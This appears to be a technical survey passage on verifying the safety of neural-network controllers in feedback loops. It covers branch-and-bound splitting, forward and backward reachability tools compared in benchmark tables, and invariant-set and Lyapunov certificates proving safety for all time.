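Branch and bound uses the specification to decide which cells to split. The tool keeps a list of undecided cells. It takes one, computes bounds for it and drops it if the bounds prove the specification. If it finds a trajectory that violates the specification, it stops and reports that trajectory. Otherwise it splits the cell in two and adds both halves to the list.

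The saving depends on how many cells remain undecided. Suppose that six state variables each need cutting into 16 pieces, but only near one corner of the initial set. A uniform grid has 16⁶ cells, about 17 million. Branch and bound reaches the corner with 24 splits, four per variable, and analyses 49 cells in total. If the difficult states form a surface that runs through the whole initial set, branch and bound may have to refine about 16⁵ cells, or a million, a number that still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

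Verifiers for single networks also split on neurons. For an unstable ReLU with input z, they consider the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, and the neuron is linear in each. Ordinary bound propagation cannot make full use of these constraints because it bounds each neuron separately. The β-CROWN extension adds the constraint to the bound, multiplied by a non-negative number. Any such multiplier gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bound.

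### Splitting inside the closed loop

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, applies branch and bound to the whole loop. It represents the horizon as a single graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for each step. Linear bounds for neurons are standard, but the plant's functions can combine several state variables, for example by multiplying speed by the cosine of the heading.

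The tool starts from the upper and lower values that OvertPoly stores at each grid point. It chooses a slope, shifts a plane with that slope down until it lies below all the lower values, and shifts another plane up until it lies above all the upper values. The bounds are sound for any slope, so the tool can optimise the slopes for tightness.

The function x² on the grid −1, 0, 1 shows why the tool may then have to split the range. At the three grid points, valid upper bounds are 1, 0 and 1, and valid lower bounds are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. If one upper line and one lower line must cover the whole range, the best pair is flat, at 1 and −0.25, with a gap of 1.25. If the tool splits the range at zero, the bounds on the right half are x and x − 0.25, and the gap falls to 0.25.

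CLIPPER can split a neuron's input, or a state variable at any step. For example, if it splits on whether the position at step 20 is at most 3, one subproblem covers the trajectories that meet this condition and the other covers the rest. It does not have to work out which initial states lead to which side. In each subproblem, it tightens the range of inputs to the controller and the bounds on every plant function that depends on the position, then recomputes the later enclosures from the smaller cell. If the split value is not on the grid, it rounds the cells outwards to the nearest grid lines, so the two may overlap.

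To choose a split, the tool works backwards through the graph and computes how sensitive the final bound is to each node. It uses this sensitivity as a rough estimate of how much the corresponding split would improve the bound, and makes the split with the highest estimate. This takes little computation.

### What CLIPPER gains

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on the discrete-time versions of 12 competition instances. The table gives each tool's time in seconds. It omits OVERTVerify, which solved the same four instances as OvertPoly. A dash means the tool did not solve or does not support the instance. An asterisk marks specifications that fail in the discrete-time version.

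| Instance (state variables) | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA, ReLU (4) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| TORA, sigmoid* (4) | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA, tanh* (4) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Small car (4) | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Pendulum* (2) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
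| Airplane* (12) | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | – |
| Attitude control (6) | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor (12) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation, standard (4) | 865 | 265 | – | – | – |
| Navigation, robust (4) | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – |

CLIPPER solved 10 instances and CORA, the next best, solved 8. Four of the specifications fail, and those instances count as solved if the tool computes the reachable sets, even though there is nothing to prove. Of the eight specifications that hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five, so the difference in proofs is one instance, attitude control. Both totals include the ReLU version of TORA, whose published definition does not fit the result. CLIPPER has a clearer advantage over OvertPoly, because it was faster on all four instances that OvertPoly supports and also accepts sigmoid and tanh networks.

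CORA's final set was the smallest on six instances and CLIPPER's on two. CLIPPER reports each set as an axis-aligned box, but in the small-car and navigation benchmarks the sets rotate with the vehicle's heading, so the boxes include extra space. Akinwande and colleagues consider this effect, called wrapping, the likely reason for CORA's advantage there. CLIPPER compensated by splitting more, so it took 14 times as long as CORA on the robust navigation controller.

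No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem in this comparison, although CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor in continuous time. In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The bounds also have to be very accurate near one corner of the initial set, where the spacecraft's speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the continuous version when the initial velocities were at most half as large. Splitting the full set would not have the same effect, because some cells would still contain the fastest states.

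To measure the value of splitting at later steps, Akinwande and colleagues let CLIPPER create 96 subproblems in two ways. One version could split the state at any step, and the other could split only the initial set:

| Instance | Splits allowed | Time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | Any step | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small car | Initial set only | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Any step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
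| Attitude control | Initial set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume when the tool could split at any step, and the runs took 25% and 15% longer. The volume of a box is the product of its widths in four or six dimensions, so the sides were only about 8% shorter on average.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in these benchmarks. In its first pass over the small car's controller, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable, and most of the error came from the plant. The benchmarks therefore test how well splitting states works, but not how well the tool chooses between states and neurons. A further experiment suggests that the plant bounds are the part to improve. When the tool broke the car's equations into elementary functions and bounded each one separately, the set at step 15 was 3.3 times smaller, but the bounds took seven times as long to compute.

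Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on a much larger network, the camera-based braking system running at 20 Hz. An earlier analysis had left 3,868 of its 10,000 cells undecided, and they settled 1,116 of these. However, a simple calculation settled 1,105 of those 1,116 without any analysis of the networks, by showing that drag alone stops the car in time even if the controller never brakes. The network analysis can therefore have added at most 11 cells. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 to require splits on the controller's neurons.

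## Does working backward from the unsafe set scale better?

A backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and finds the states from which the controller would drive the system into it. If the initial set contains none of these states, the system is safe. The same backward analysis can be reused for any number of initial sets, whereas a forward analysis can be reused for any number of unsafe sets. Everett and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the direction according to which set the engineer knows in advance and which one changes often.

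The analysis works back from a target, which can be an unsafe set or a goal. Two sets of earlier states matter:

- The backreachable set contains every state from which some admissible control input would bring the plant into the target. It depends on the plant and the control limits, but not on the controller.
- The backprojection set contains only the states from which this particular controller does so.

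Suppose the input u in the earlier plant x⁺ = x + u is limited to between −2 and 2, and the target is [0.5, 1]. A state at −1.5 can just reach the target with u = 2, and a state at 3 can just reach it with u = −2, so the backreachable set is [−1.5, 3]. The controller u = −0.5x halves the state, so its backprojection set is only [1, 2]. If the target is unsafe and the system starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the backprojection set proves that the system is safe for this step. The backreachable set does not, because a different controller could drive those states into the target.

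### Outer sets for avoiding, inner sets for reaching

If a tool has proved only that the network's output lies within 0.1 of −0.5x, it can compute two approximations of the backprojection set:

| Set | Which states it contains | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Some output within the bounds leads to the target | [0.8, 2.2] |
| Inner | Every output within the bounds leads to the target | [1.2, 1.8] |

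*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) explains that avoid specifications need the outer set and reach specifications need the inner one. Swapping them gives false proofs. If the true output is exactly −0.5x, every state in [1.05, 1.15] enters the target, but the inner set contains none of these states, so using it for an avoid proof would wrongly certify them as safe. The outer set contains all of [0.85, 0.95], but those states move to [0.425, 0.475] and miss the target, so the outer set cannot be used for a reach proof.

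Inner sets are also more fragile. If the output bounds widen from ±0.1 to ±0.3, the outer set grows to [0.4, 2.6], but the inner set becomes empty, because the possible next states from any starting point span 0.6 and the target is only 0.5 wide.

### A detour around inverting the network

For systems without networks, switching from forward to backward analysis takes little more than a change of variables. Neural networks are harder to reverse because they discard information. A ReLU outputs zero for every input at or below zero, so an output of zero could have come from an infinite range of inputs. A controller that turns two state variables into one control input also gives many states the same control input. If a tool worked back through the network layer by layer, the sets it computed could quickly become unbounded. Some researchers have designed invertible networks, but a method that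 required them would exclude most existing controllers.

In 2021, Everett and colleagues found a way to avoid the inversion for linear plants:

1. The tool ignores the network and uses the control limits to put a box around the backreachable set. This takes two linear programs per state variable.
2. It runs CROWN over this box in the usual forward direction to bound the controller's output.
3. It solves for the states that reach the target under every output between those bounds.

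The last step gives an inner set. The paper tests a single backward step on the double integrator from its forward experiments. With the goal cut into 2 × 2 cells, the inner set had clear gaps, mainly because the computation found no qualifying states for some cells. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, covered the goal better.

Rober, Everett and How changed "every output" in the third step to "some output", which gives outer sets. They also extended the method to several time steps by using each outer set as the target for the time step before it.

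### Working back over several steps

This repetition brings back the wrapping effect, which a multi-step version reduces by keeping the constraints for all the steps up to the target in one linear program. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, compared three variants on the double integrator. The error is again the relative excess area, here of the last outer set:

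| Method | Approach | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | One step at a time | 0.86 s | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | Multi-step from the start | 0.84 s | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | One step at a time, then multi-step refinement | 1.43 s | 2.97 |

Splitting the backreachable set into smaller cells reduced HyBReach-LP's error further, but not to zero. The linear programs require a trajectory to pass through each intermediate box, and these boxes contain states that never reach the target.

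The advantage of working backward was clearest for a robot avoiding a square obstacle. The robot's state is its two coordinates, and a network with two layers of 10 neurons chooses its velocity. From a small square to the left of the obstacle, some starting states lead above it and others below. Because the network is continuous, the true reachable set is connected and bends around the obstacle. A convex set that contains both routes also covers the obstacle, so forward analysis failed to prove safety, after 0.5 seconds of computation. Splitting the initial set would have helped only with a cut exactly along the line where the controller switches between the two routes. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and did not touch the initial set, so HyBReach-LP proved safety in 2.0 seconds.

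In a nonlinear version of the robot, the network chooses a speed and a heading. The tool encoded the loop as a MILP, as OVERT does. It proved safety over nine steps, but the backward sets extended far to the right of the obstacle, and simulated samples confirmed that some states there lead into it. Rober and colleagues traced the fault to the training data, which gave headings as angles from 0 to 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the desired heading was close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it. A continuous network must pass through π in between, and a heading of π sends the robot left, into the obstacle. The robot in the test was safe because it started on the left. With angles from −π to π, the fault would have been on the left too.

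They also verified a linearised quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two layers of 20 neurons. Cutting every variable into five parts gave 15,625 cells and took 3,796 seconds. Solving the linear programs more efficiently, and skipping those that could not enlarge the result, reduced the time to 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting needed only 750 cells and 28 seconds. It samples states that reach the target, draws a box around them and splits only outside that box, much as simulation-guided splitting does in forward analysis.

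The quadrotor's first backward set lay entirely inside the obstacle, so no state outside the obstacle can enter it in one step. The same holds for every later step, so the computation could stop after one backward step.

### Shrinking the region before relaxing the network

The backreachable set is often much larger than the backprojection set, so CROWN has to bound the network over many irrelevant states. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) removes these states gradually. The first outer set already contains the whole backprojection set, so DRIP can run CROWN again over that smaller set, get tighter bounds and compute a new outer set.

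In the example with one state variable, suppose the error in the output bounds is proportional to the width of the region. The first round uses the backreachable set, which is 4.5 wide, so the error is 0.1 and the outer set is [0.8, 2.2]. The second round uses that outer set, which is only 1.4 wide, so the error falls to about 0.03 and the new outer set is [0.94, 2.06]. After a few more rounds, the result settles at about [0.95, 2.05], close to the true set, [1, 2].

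DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes. It takes the directions of the new facets from the target and the network bounds, so the analyst does not have to choose them. CROWN normally requires a box as its input region. Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so DRIP adds a linear layer in front of the loop that turns these weights into a state.

On the double integrator, DRIP's error was 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, in a similar time (about 0.3 seconds) and without splitting. But over several steps, every refinement adds facets, and each set, with all its facets, becomes the target for the next. In the worst case, the number of facets grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five refinements per step over five steps could produce thousands of facets, even with only two state variables. The tool could replace each polytope with a simpler one, but that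 would reintroduce some wrapping.

For the linear robot, DRIP needed only one step. With the obstacle split into four cells, 15 refinements shrank the backward set until it lay inside the obstacle. A robot that starts anywhere outside the obstacle will therefore never be inside it at a sampling instant.

### FABRIC's outer sets

DRIP handles only linear plants. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends its refinement loop to nonlinear ones. The paper's method, DRiPy, combines OvertPoly's bounds on the plant with the network in a MILP, then finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system can reach the target. These values define a box, which becomes the region for the next round. DRiPy stops after 10 rounds or when the box's volume shrinks by less than about 1%.

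They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the earlier method for nonlinear plants, on three systems: TORA (the cart with a rotating weight), the small car and the attitude-control model. These are the results for five backward steps from the unsafe set with medium-sized controllers:

| System (state variables) | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (4) | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
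| Small car (4) | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude control (6) | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

DRiPy's refined sets were about 40 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's for the car and nearly 3,000 times smaller for attitude control. Part of the difference arises because HyBReach-MILP often reached the limit of 900 seconds per solver call, and the comparison then used the looser bounds the solver had proved by then. HyBReach-MILP's set for attitude control covered 63% of the operating domain, so it excluded little. Halving or doubling the number of neurons per layer hardly changed the volume of DRiPy's refined sets.

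DRiPy needs no control limits because it starts from the operating domain, the region in which the engineer expects the system to stay. But it searches for earlier states only inside that region, so it could miss a trajectory that leaves and returns. The published settings for the car give an initial speed of about 1.5, which is outside the domain's range of −1 to 1, though this may be a misprint.

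### Finding an inner set

For reach specifications, Akinwande and colleagues first compute an outer set, then search it for a box from which the system certainly reaches the goal. A forward analysis confirms each result. If the forward enclosure of the box lies inside the goal, the box is a sound inner set, however the tool found it. They propose three ways to search:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, by a separate factor for each state variable, until the forward analysis succeeds.
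- CRISP samples states in the outer box and keeps those that reach the goal. It then finds a large box inside their convex hull, which need not have the same centre as the outer box.
- CLEAN looks for a large box that contains none of the samples that miss the goal. This suits sets with holes, but each such sample adds binary variables to the optimisation problem.

If the forward analysis rejects a box from CRISP or CLEAN, the tool searches again inside that box, up to 10 times.

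The only earlier tool for inner sets of nonlinear neural loops was BURNS, which Sidrane and Tumova introduced in 2025. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented it for their comparison. BURNS takes its samples from the whole operating domain and does not confirm its result with a separate forward analysis. These are the results for five steps back from the goal, again with medium-sized controllers:

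| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 33 s, volume 0.00064 | 6.7 s, volume 0.00002 | 8.8 s, volume 0.00038 | 6.8 s, volume 0.000002 |
| Small car | 1,524 s, no usable set | 126 s, volume 0.006 | 117 s, volume 0.034 | 36 s, volume 0.015 |
| Attitude control | Failed | 18,528 s, volume 0.00013 | 5,724 s, volume 0.00067 | 14,280 s, volume 0.00045 |

BURNS found the largest set for TORA but none for the other two systems. For attitude control it used up to 50 million samples before memory ran out. A six-dimensional grid of that size has only about 19 points per variable. Sampling inside the outer set makes far better use of the same number of points. CRISP gave the largest confirmed set in eight of the nine cases across all controller sizes, but it needed more than an hour and a half for attitude control.

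### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC divides the horizon into forward steps from the initial set and backward steps from the target. For an avoid specification, every forward enclosure must miss the unsafe set, and the last one must also miss all the outer backward sets. For a reach specification, the last forward enclosure must fit inside the inner backward set.

The backward part covered at most a quarter of the horizon, because Akinwande and colleagues expect a backward step to take more computation than a forward one. They compared FABRIC with OvertPoly's forward method. The times for the largest controllers were:

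| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Small car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

For the car, FABRIC was more than seven times as fast as forward analysis on each specification. However, one forward run checks both specifications, whereas FABRIC needs a run for each. Its two runs for the car took 793 seconds in total, which is still 3.7 times as fast. With the smaller car controllers, the two runs together were 2.2 to 2.3 times as fast as forward analysis. For attitude control they took twice as long, and for TORA nearly eight times as long.

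Replacing only three of the car's 50 forward steps with backward ones saved a surprising amount of time, but the saving may come from shorter forward chains rather than the change of direction. FABRIC analysed the 47 forward steps in four chains of 10 and one of 7. If the forward-only run used five chains of 10, as in the earlier OvertPoly experiments, its last chain was three steps longer, which can add a lot of time. A forward-only run that split its last 10 steps into chains of 7 and 3 would show how much the backward steps contribute, but the published comparison does not include one.

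### Where the accumulated error goes

If forward and backward analysis used the same bounds at every step and could represent their sets exactly, they would give the same answer, because both would determine whether the relaxed model has a trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set. In practice, their results differ because they simplify different sets and relax the network over different regions. Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotopes can represent backward sets exactly for ReLU loops with linear plants, but the number of binary entries grows as it does in forward analysis.

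A contracting controller keeps forward sets small but makes backward sets grow. The controller u = −0.5x halves distances with each step forward in time, so it doubles them with each step backward. Suppose the formula and its error of ±0.1 hold for all states. Three steps back from [0.5, 1], the true set is [4, 8] and the outer set is [2.6, 9.4]. In forward analysis, the same errors never add up to more than ±0.2. A real network would usually make the difference larger, because its bounds loosen as the region widens.

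Backward analysis works best when the controller steers away from the unsafe set, so that few states lead there. For the linear quadrotor and DRIP's robot, the first backward set lay inside the obstacle, so there were no later steps over which errors could accumulate. In attitude control, the unsafe box has a volume of about 0.00043, but after five backward steps, or half a second, even DRiPy's refined set had a volume of 125. That is about 290,000 times as large, with sides about eight times as long on average. Some of this growth may come from the spreading of the system itself rather than the looseness of the method, but the volumes alone do not show how much.

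Inner sets have the opposite problem. The goal for attitude control has a volume of 1, but CRISP's inner set five steps earlier had a volume of 0.00067. A forward enclosure would have to fit into a box whose sides average about 30% of the goal's. More backward steps shorten the forward analysis but can leave a much smaller set for the enclosure to fit into.

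## Can safety be proved for all time rather than for a fixed horizon?

Most safety proofs cover a fixed number of steps, but for the linear quadrotor, backward analysis gave one with no time limit. A robot that hovers or balances runs for an unknown number of steps, and a guarantee for the first 50 does not cover the 51st. No algorithm can decide for every ReLU loop whether the system is safe for all time, but a tool can prove it for a particular loop by showing that the states return to where they started or by finding a safe set that they never leave.

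### Returning to the initial set

Suppose that a tool has computed enclosures for steps 1 to k. The initial set and all the enclosures before step k avoid the unsafe set, and the enclosure at step k lies inside the initial set. The loop is then safe for all time:

1. Every trajectory from the initial set is safe up to step k, because the enclosures contain it.
2. At step k it is back in the initial set, at a state from which another trajectory could have started.
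3. The next k steps are therefore safe too and end in the initial set again, and so on without limit.

The trajectories may leave the initial set in between. If the initial set is a box, the containment check takes only two comparisons per state variable.

A tool that works one step at a time can also stop when an enclosure lies inside any earlier one, because it has already computed where every state in that earlier enclosure goes next. This check is not valid for enclosures computed in long chains from the initial set, because each can contain states that no trajectory reaches, and the tool never computed where those states go next.

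The third line of the proof holds only if the loop follows the same rule at every step. A vehicle that burns fuel therefore returns to its starting state only if its mass, counted as a state variable, returns along with its position and speed. A controller's memory must count as a state variable too. Zhang and Xu start their recurrent networks with the memory at zero, so the proof would also require the memory at step k to lie within the set of starting values.

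The bounds on disturbances must also hold for all time. With a sampled controller, the return must occur at a sampling instant, because between samples the plant is still responding to an older reading. The enclosures must cover the motion between samples as well, or the vehicle could hit a wall between samples in every cycle.

A loose enclosure can fail to show that the reachable states return to the initial set. The earlier loop turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies it by 0.9. If it starts from an upright square, then after two steps the true square is upright again and 0.81 times as wide, so it fits inside the initial one. If each box is computed from the previous one, the boxes grow at every step and never fit. Computing both steps together gives the smaller box and proves safety for all time, provided that the box for the first step avoids the unsafe set.

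The size of the initial set also matters. In the earlier illustration with disturbances of 0.015 per step, enclosures narrower than 0.1 or wider than 0.3 grow. If all the sets share a centre, the tool can find a return only for initial widths from 0.1 to 0.3, although the true set returns from any width above 0.075. An engineer whose initial set is 0.05 wide can enlarge it to 0.2 and prove the claim for the larger set, which includes the original.

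### Conditions on a single step

A certificate replaces the sequence of enclosures with a condition on one step. Let F be the closed-loop update. A set S is invariant if F(x) lies in S for every x in S. If S contains the initial set and no unsafe states, the loop is safe for all time. Engineers usually describe S by a function:

- A barrier function h is at least 0 on the initial set and negative on the unsafe set. Whenever h(x) ≥ 0, it also satisfies h(F(x)) ≥ 0, so the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form an invariant set.
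- A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1. Its value falls at every step, so trajectories also converge to the target. The set of states from which they converge is the region of attraction.

For example, the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u is unstable without control. Let the controller be

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

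The controller outputs −x for states between −1 and 1, −1 for states above that range, and 1 for states below it. The loop therefore halves any state between −1 and 1, and moves a state x above 1 to 1.5x − 1. At x = 2 the controller just holds the state in place, and beyond that it is too weak to stop the state from growing. The region of attraction is the interval between −2 and 2.

Suppose that the system starts within ±1.5 and that states beyond ±1.8 are unsafe. A natural candidate for S is [−1.6, 1.6], with the barrier function h(x) = 1.6 − |x|. Over this interval, CROWN's lines bound the next state between 0.6875x − 0.3 and 0.6875x + 0.3, so it stays between −1.4 and 1.4. This range lies inside S, so one pass through the network is enough to prove that S is invariant.

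If the tool bounds the controller separately, it can show only that u lies between −1 and 1 and that the next state lies within ±3.4. The proof therefore fails, as it did for every box in the linear example of Jafarpour and colleagues.

Proving convergence takes slightly more work. With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, the next state must be at most 0.9 times as far from zero as the current one. The bounds above are too loose near zero, since at x = 0.1 they allow a next state of 0.37. If the tool splits the interval at zero, the upper bound on the right half becomes 0.875x, which is enough, and the left half follows by symmetry. Larger sets leave less margin. The state 1.9 moves only to 1.85, less than 3% closer to zero, so the bounds there would have to be almost exact.

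### Paying in dimensions instead of steps

Because the tool analyses only one step, no error accumulates over time. But the condition must hold at every state in S, whereas a reachability tool only has to cover the states near the trajectories. The number of cells depends on the size of the region as well as the number of state variables. Doubling the region's width in every dimension at the same cell size multiplies the work by 16 in four dimensions and by 256 in eight. Disturbances add variables, and a check for contraction compares pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables.

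In continuous time, a tool can prove that a closed set is invariant by checking only its boundary, since by Nagumo's theorem the set is invariant if the velocity does not point outwards anywhere on the boundary. In discrete time, checking the boundary is not enough, because a state can jump over it from the interior. For example, the rule x⁺ = 1.5 − 1.5|x| sends both ends of [−1, 1] to 0, but it sends 0 to 1.5, which is outside the set.

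*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) applies Nagumo's theorem to linear plants with ReLU controllers. The method divides the state space into regions where the controller is affine and analyses only those that touch the boundary of the candidate set. On a flat piece of boundary inside one region, the outward speed is an affine function of the state, so its maximum occurs at a corner. Checking a limited number of corner points therefore proves invariance for the whole set, which need not be convex. Analysing only the boundary avoids most of the regions when the set is large, but the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the state space.

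A barrier function can itself be a ReLU network, but the usual derivative condition does not apply at the network's kinks, where its gradient is undefined. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) derives a separate condition for each linear region of the network and proves that, under a stated assumption, the set defined by the barrier is invariant exactly when all of these conditions hold. A violated condition therefore proves that this set is not invariant, but the closed-loop system may still be safe, because a different invariant set could prove its safety.

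### Invariant sets from an interval method

In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) search for invariant sets with the interval method they also use for reachability. The method moves the lower and upper limits of a box according to bounds on the velocity at each face. If no lower limit is moving down and no upper limit is moving up, no trajectory can leave the box, so a single evaluation proves it invariant.

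They also prove that the boxes then keep shrinking towards a final box, which attracts every trajectory that starts in the first. Each of these later boxes is also invariant. Running the calculation backwards in time gives larger invariant boxes until the condition fails. A failed test would rule out invariance only if the velocity bounds were exact.

Axis-aligned boxes do not suit mechanical systems, because the face where a position is highest also contains states with positive velocity, which leave the box immediately whatever the controller does. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore transform the coordinates to match the linearised closed-loop system near its equilibrium, which turns the boxes into parallelepipeds.

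The test case has eight state variables, two positions and two velocities for each of two vehicles, a leader and a follower. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader towards the origin, and the follower uses a conventional control rule. The network had already been trained to imitate an optimising controller that steers around four round obstacles. Verifying the first invariant set took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 sets took 40.28 seconds.

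The set that took 0.38 seconds is small. It allows the leader's positions and velocities to differ from equilibrium by at most 0.06, and the follower's positions by at most 0.25 and velocities by at most 0.325. The nearest obstacle is about 3.4 from the origin, so the set covers where the vehicles come to rest but not their drive around the obstacles. The analysis also assumes continuous feedback, which can lead to a different conclusion from sampled control, as it did for the pendulum.

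### Checking neural Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can describe sets of more varied shapes, and many researchers train a neural network to represent it. Bound propagation works on boxes, however, and the set where V(x) < ρ is rarely a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a test that a tool can run on a surrounding box B. At every state x in B, at least one of these must hold:

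- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the set in question; or
- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and F(x) lies in B.

A state in B with V(x) < ρ must satisfy the second condition, so the next state is also in B and has a lower V. The set of such states is therefore invariant. The tool splits B into cells by branch and bound and drops a cell once its bounds prove that one of the two conditions holds throughout the cell. Requiring V to decrease throughout B would be simpler, but a valid certificate often fails this requirement because the corners of B may lie outside the region of attraction.

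The tutorial extends the test to disturbances by assuming that each one raises V by at most v. From V(x) = ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which does not exceed ρ if v is at most κρ. In the one-dimensional example, with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.6, this permits disturbances of up to 0.16 per step. States actually stay in the set under disturbances of up to 0.2, because without a disturbance the loop brings every state in the set within ±1.4 in one step.

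Both sides of the decrease condition approach zero near the target, so even a tiny bounding error can prevent a proof there. The tutorial's continuous-time version therefore excludes a small set around the target, where V is below some level c₁, and proves the decrease only between c₁ and a higher level c₂. It also checks that no trajectory escapes where the larger set, with V below c₂, meets the side of the box. Trajectories then enter the small set in finite time and stay there, which is enough for safety but does not prove convergence to the target.

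*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) closes this gap for a system with three state variables, in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over a chosen region, up to a small tolerance. Close to the target, the proof relies on the linearised loop, whose eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or less. In numerical tests, the Lyapunov function V also decreased over a set larger than the certified one. This suggests a larger region of attraction but does not prove it, because trajectories that start outside the certified set could still leave the area where V decreases.

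According to the tutorial, solvers of this kind scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, while α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of cells at once. Another way to save work is to make each cell's bounds tighter. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses Taylor expansions for networks with smooth activations. If Φ is the function that must not be negative and H limits its curvature, then at any state within a distance r of the cell's centre c,

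Φ(x) ≥ Φ(c) − |∇Φ(c)|·r − H·r²/2.

The value and slope at the centre are exact, and the curvature term shrinks rapidly as the cells get smaller. The method proves the condition to a chosen accuracy but, like the tutorial's method, only outside an excluded region. It does not suit ReLU networks, because their curvature is not bounded at the kinks.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor that moves in a plane, a system that normally has six state variables. To avoid trigonometric functions, the benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Each task covers a randomly chosen ring of states between two levels of the Lyapunov function V, so solving one task certifies only part of the region. The result applies to the approximating network, and a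 proof for the quadrotor would also have to bound the difference between that network and the quadrotor's dynamics.

### Controllers that came with their certificates

The controller and the Lyapunov function in this benchmark were trained together, and many published certificates were produced the same way. A common method alternates between training and searching for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, adding those states to the training data. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial warns that this method usually needs a specially designed starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify.

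Certified training uses the verifier's bounds directly. It divides the region into cells, computes a lower bound on the condition in each, and adjusts both networks to raise the bounds that are still negative. It splits a cell when training cannot make its bound positive. On the planar quadrotor, the resulting networks were five times faster to verify than those trained by searching for violations.

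Such results show that engineers can build a controller that is easy to certify. They are weak evidence about controllers already in use, which were not designed for verification. If the check fails for an existing controller, the control loop may be unsafe, the candidate function may be unsuitable, or the bounds may be too loose.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) constructs V for a controller that has already been trained. It starts from the value function, an estimate of the total future cost from each state, which reinforcement learning usually produces along with the controller. Because training discounts later costs, this function can rise along a trajectory even when the loop is stable. The method therefore adds a correction network to the value function and requires only that a weighted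 average of V over the next M steps be lower than V's current value.

This helps with the loop that turns and shrinks the state. Let V be the larger of the two coordinates in absolute value. From the state (1, 1), V rises from 1 to 1.27 after one step and then falls to 0.81. Because of that rise, V is not a Lyapunov function, but it passes the relaxed test with M = 2 if all the weight is on the second step. As in the containment proof, the state may leave the set V(x) ≤ ρ at intermediate steps, so a safety proof must check those steps too. As before, checking M steps together requires M copies of the loop.

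Long and colleagues measure the improvement from using more steps on the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with an optimal linear controller. The loop is stable if the discount factor exceeds 1/3. An existing one-step test certifies stability only above 0.81, and the two-step version lowers this to 0.62. More steps bring the limit close to 1/3. The gap arises because the test works with bounds on the cost. It is not a limitation of Lyapunov functions, since V = x² decreases whenever this loop is stable. For nonlinear systems, they report certificates for policies trained beforehand on standard simulated tasks. They claim larger formally verified regions for controllers trained together with the certificate.

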